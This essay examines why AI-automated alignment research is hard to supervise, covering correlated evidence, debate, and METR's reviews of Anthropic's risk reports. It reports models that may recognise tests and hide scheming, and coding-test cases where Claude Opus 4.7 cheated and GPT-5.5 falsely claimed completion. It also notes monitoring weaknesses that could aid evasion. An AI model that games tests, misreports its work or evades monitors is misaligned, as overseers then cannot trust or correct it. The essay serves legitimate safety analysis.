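A task is crisp if it has a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem. It is fuzzy if reasonable experts can disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people rarely misidentify one, so a developer can train a model on their answers. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A model trained on people's answers to such a task learns their mistakes.

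Bowkis and colleagues think that every serious safety assessment involves tasks that no test can score. Researchers have to decide what an experiment shows about the property they care about. A model that answers honestly in 500 test conversations may be honest, or it may have recognised the tests. Researchers also have to combine many pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

In the plan the paper examines, a company uses each generation of agents to study the next. The agents and their human colleagues estimate the probability that the new model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company puts the new model to work, including on assessing its successor. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

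The plan could also fail openly, if nobody found a way to make the next model safe. The company would then at least know not to release it.

### Why the errors may be harder to find

Human safety research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that agents' errors will be harder to find.

The most important is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones (again, the numbers are invented). They catch 74 and miss 26. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, which leaves 28. Reviewers catch about nine of these and miss about 19.

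The research has improved, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 74% to 33%. Anyone still using the old rate would think about three errors got through, when the real number is 19. If some of the subtle errors make results look better, training will add more of them.

Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. That is easy to fix once somebody spots it. But models can also recognise authorship from clues that people miss, so the wording of a test could reveal that it is a test even if the wording looks normal to a human reviewer.

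Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They also produce more research than people do, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper. An assessment that cites hundreds of papers can contain more hidden connections between them.

Finally, keeping a superhuman system under control may take arguments that people can't follow. AI has already written mathematical proofs like this. A computer can check a proof line by line, but no program can check whether an honesty test measures honesty.

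The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Optimisation pressure has the best support, because AI reviewers gave reworded abstracts higher marks for soundness even though the experiments hadn't changed. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But people caught those failures, and the developers had deliberately chosen impossible tasks. The point about incomprehensible arguments is a forecast. Nobody has compared how many undetected errors agents and people make in safety research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that the agents' work could contain more.

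### Waiting for the failure

Science usually survives bad judgement because later work exposes the mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up this idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm.

People may not discover that a safety assessment was over-optimistic until the model is released. If the model can do irreversible damage, the correction comes too late.

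Safety research arguably gets some feedback, because companies already learn from failures. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. Those failures were survivable and presumably taught the developers something.

But the feedback comes from models whose deception people can still mostly catch. Bowkis and colleagues point out that today's models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A more capable model might do neither, so its developers would see fewer small failures and could easily mistake this for progress.

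### Adding up ten studies

Even if every study is correct, researchers can make mistakes when they combine the results. Suppose they run ten studies on a new model. A safe model always passes each study, and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. The new model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model would pass all ten with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, so the results favour safety by 59,049 to 1.

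Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the ten studies share a flaw that lets every unsafe model pass. Perhaps the model can tell when it is in a test, or perhaps all ten studies assume the same mistaken theory of how models behave. The probability that an unsafe model passes everything is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.100015,

and the results favour safety by only about 10 to 1.

The risk of releasing the model depends on how likely it was to be unsafe before testing. If the researchers initially put that chance at 20%, ten independent passes would reduce it to about 1 in 236,000. With the possible flaw, ten passes would reduce it only to 2.4%, or 1 in 41.

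In general, if s is the chance of a shared flaw, passing n studies favours safety by

1 / (s + (1 − s)(1/3)ⁿ) to 1.

| Studies passed | Odds for safety if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10.0 to 1 |

The right-hand column can never exceed 10 to 1, however many studies the model passes. A company could have the same agent write another 90 papers of this kind and learn almost nothing from them. It would learn more by looking for the shared flaw. If it reduced the chance of such a flaw from 10% to 1%, the same ten passes would favour safety by about 100 to 1.

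Checking studies in pairs can miss flaws they share. Suppose each of three studies has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the third is flawed exactly when the other two are both flawed or both sound. Any two of the studies are statistically independent, but the chance that all three are flawed is 25%, twice what it would be if they were fully independent.

Engineers who assess safety-critical systems sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues think the diagrams could help, although people can draw only the dependences they know about. An agent could also pick a few key papers for people to combine, but then the assessment relies on the agent's choice.

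They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy would be the score. People could then read the condensed version properly. But the score rewards predicting the original conclusions even when they are wrong because of a shared flaw.

### A real assessment and its reviewers

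Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has to combine evidence in this way. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this claim on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how the company trained the new models, and the company's tests of their alignment. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

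The overall claim is stronger than any of the four grounds supports alone. That is reasonable if the grounds are fairly independent, but they probably overlap. Anthropic must have judged its earlier models partly by similar tests, so any kind of misalignment that the tests miss would also be missing from those models' record. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer of Claude models.

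Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments and say that none of their conclusions changed.

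They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

So METR and Anthropic agreed on the verdict but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it. A lack of capability only makes a model safe until a more capable successor arrives, and the case for that successor will have to rely on the evidence that METR found weak.

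The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a list of what monitors miss would help someone trying to evade monitoring. But people who read only the public version could not tell that it made the monitoring look better than it was, much as reviewers of ordinary papers tend to miss what an author leaves out.

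### Making more problems measurable

Researchers at Anthropic hope to turn more alignment problems into problems a test can score, so that agents can work on them as they did in the company's two studies. This is the most practical of the proposed answers, and it would leave fewer problems that depend on judgement.

But someone still has to choose the test and judge what its results mean for a model in use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a technical paper on the study of ten alignment failures, acknowledges that its tests are proxies for misbehaviour after release. The study did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper also warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

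The difficulty grows if agents begin to design the tests. People invented the score used in the weak-to-strong study, called "performance gap recovered". If an agent invents the next score and that score has a subtle flaw, every study that tries to raise it inherits the flaw, and a hundred successful studies could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Training on tasks that have answers

A developer could instead train agents on checkable research tasks and hope that their skill generalises to uncheckable ones. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design an experiment to test whether a new model is honest. The two tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts well may have learned something about why models lie.

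The agent may also have learned only how models behave in those particular tests. If the tests don't measure honesty reliably, practice at predicting their results won't help. The developer can't settle this by grading the agent's experiments either, because people grade such experiments badly.

Some people in the industry expect that training on a wider range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement everywhere. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. Models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can tell good writing from bad, so developers can train directly on their ratings. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where people's ratings are wrong.

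Researchers could test generalisation on problems solved after the model's training cutoff. They would give an agent the notes and code from the first half of a finished project, then compare its next decisions with what turned out to work. Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test with unpublished papers, and their agents did poorly. A better result would be evidence of research judgement, but only on questions that can be answered in hindsight. Researchers can't learn in hindsight whether a model that never misbehaved would have done so with more power.

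### Debate

Scalable oversight means helping people judge work they couldn't judge on their own, usually by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Bowkis paper, helped propose one version, called debate, in 2018.

Two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. One gives an argument for the claim, and the other disputes a step in it. The defender divides that step into smaller ones, the opponent disputes one of those, and so on until the disputed step is small enough for the judge to check. If the defender divides each step into ten, the judge can settle an argument of 1,000 small steps after three rounds by checking only one of them. When the argument is a deduction from true premises, a false conclusion means at least one step is false, so a good enough opponent can always find a false step to dispute.

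This should work well for claims about what an experiment found, because the opponent can point to a line in the logs. It works less well for a safety assessment. In the ten-study example, every study is accurate, and the mistake is treating them as independent. An opponent could point this out, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely a shared flaw is. The ten passes favour safety by about 100 to 1 if that estimate is 1%, but only by about 3 to 1 if it is 30%.

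The debate has still helped by reducing a huge body of research to one disputed number, but people are bad at judging numbers of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question is useful as long as people judge the parts better than the whole, but say nobody knows whether that holds for safety research. The same difficulty affects other methods, such as recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate more capable systems.

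One way to test debate is to give non-experts questions that only experts can answer, with and without a debate, and measure how much closer the debate brings them to the experts' answers. Bowkis and colleagues want these trials to include questions with correlated evidence, which existing methods handle worst. Success would be encouraging, but it would not show that debate can help where even the experts are wrong.

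### Reviewers with different training

To guard against a shared flaw, a company could also use researchers and reviewers that have less in common. Suppose one model runs five of the ten studies and a very different model runs the other five with its own methods. Each set has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that lets every unsafe model pass. Passing all ten would then favour safety by 93 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 before, with no extra studies.

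The gain depends on the flaws being separate. Models from different companies learn from much the same text, and their developers read the same papers. If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw common to both sets, the odds fall to about 17 to 1, a modest improvement on the 10 to 1 without a second company's model.

Human reviewers can also differ in training and outlook. A company could choose its reviewers more carefully, or use the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their judgements. These steps are cheap and worth taking. Bowkis and colleagues doubt they will be enough, because a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make.

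One proposed way to measure what a mixed group misses is to have one team prompt an agent to hide errors across a body of research while another team tries to find them with its own agents. This contest would reveal weaknesses in the review process, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to hide.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers can judge only what they see, so Anthropic has started giving some of them more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

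Access to internal tools is a good answer to selective reporting. The withheld examples changed METR's opinion of the monitoring, and people with that access should find more such examples without relying on the company to choose what to show them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

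Gyges is right that a guest is not a regulator. The social ties also matter because people who work and socialise together tend to share assumptions, and a reviewer who shares a company's assumptions adds less evidence than one who doesn't. METR's reviews still have value, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

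Evaluators who have access to non-public data can still be unsure what it means. In November METR published two documents based on much more non-public data than the October review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

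METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers could not see most of the evidence it had found most informative for the acceleration assessment, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year had needed far less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

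Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Investigators should therefore look for new evidence, as scientists do, instead of only checking what a company says.

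Publishing the evidence guards against correlated judgement better than only giving evaluators access to it. Six evaluators and the company's own staff may all accept the same mistaken theory, and a scientist elsewhere who rejects it can notice the mistake only if the evidence is public. Publication also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire friendly ones. However, published details can help competitors and attackers. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and in its own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.
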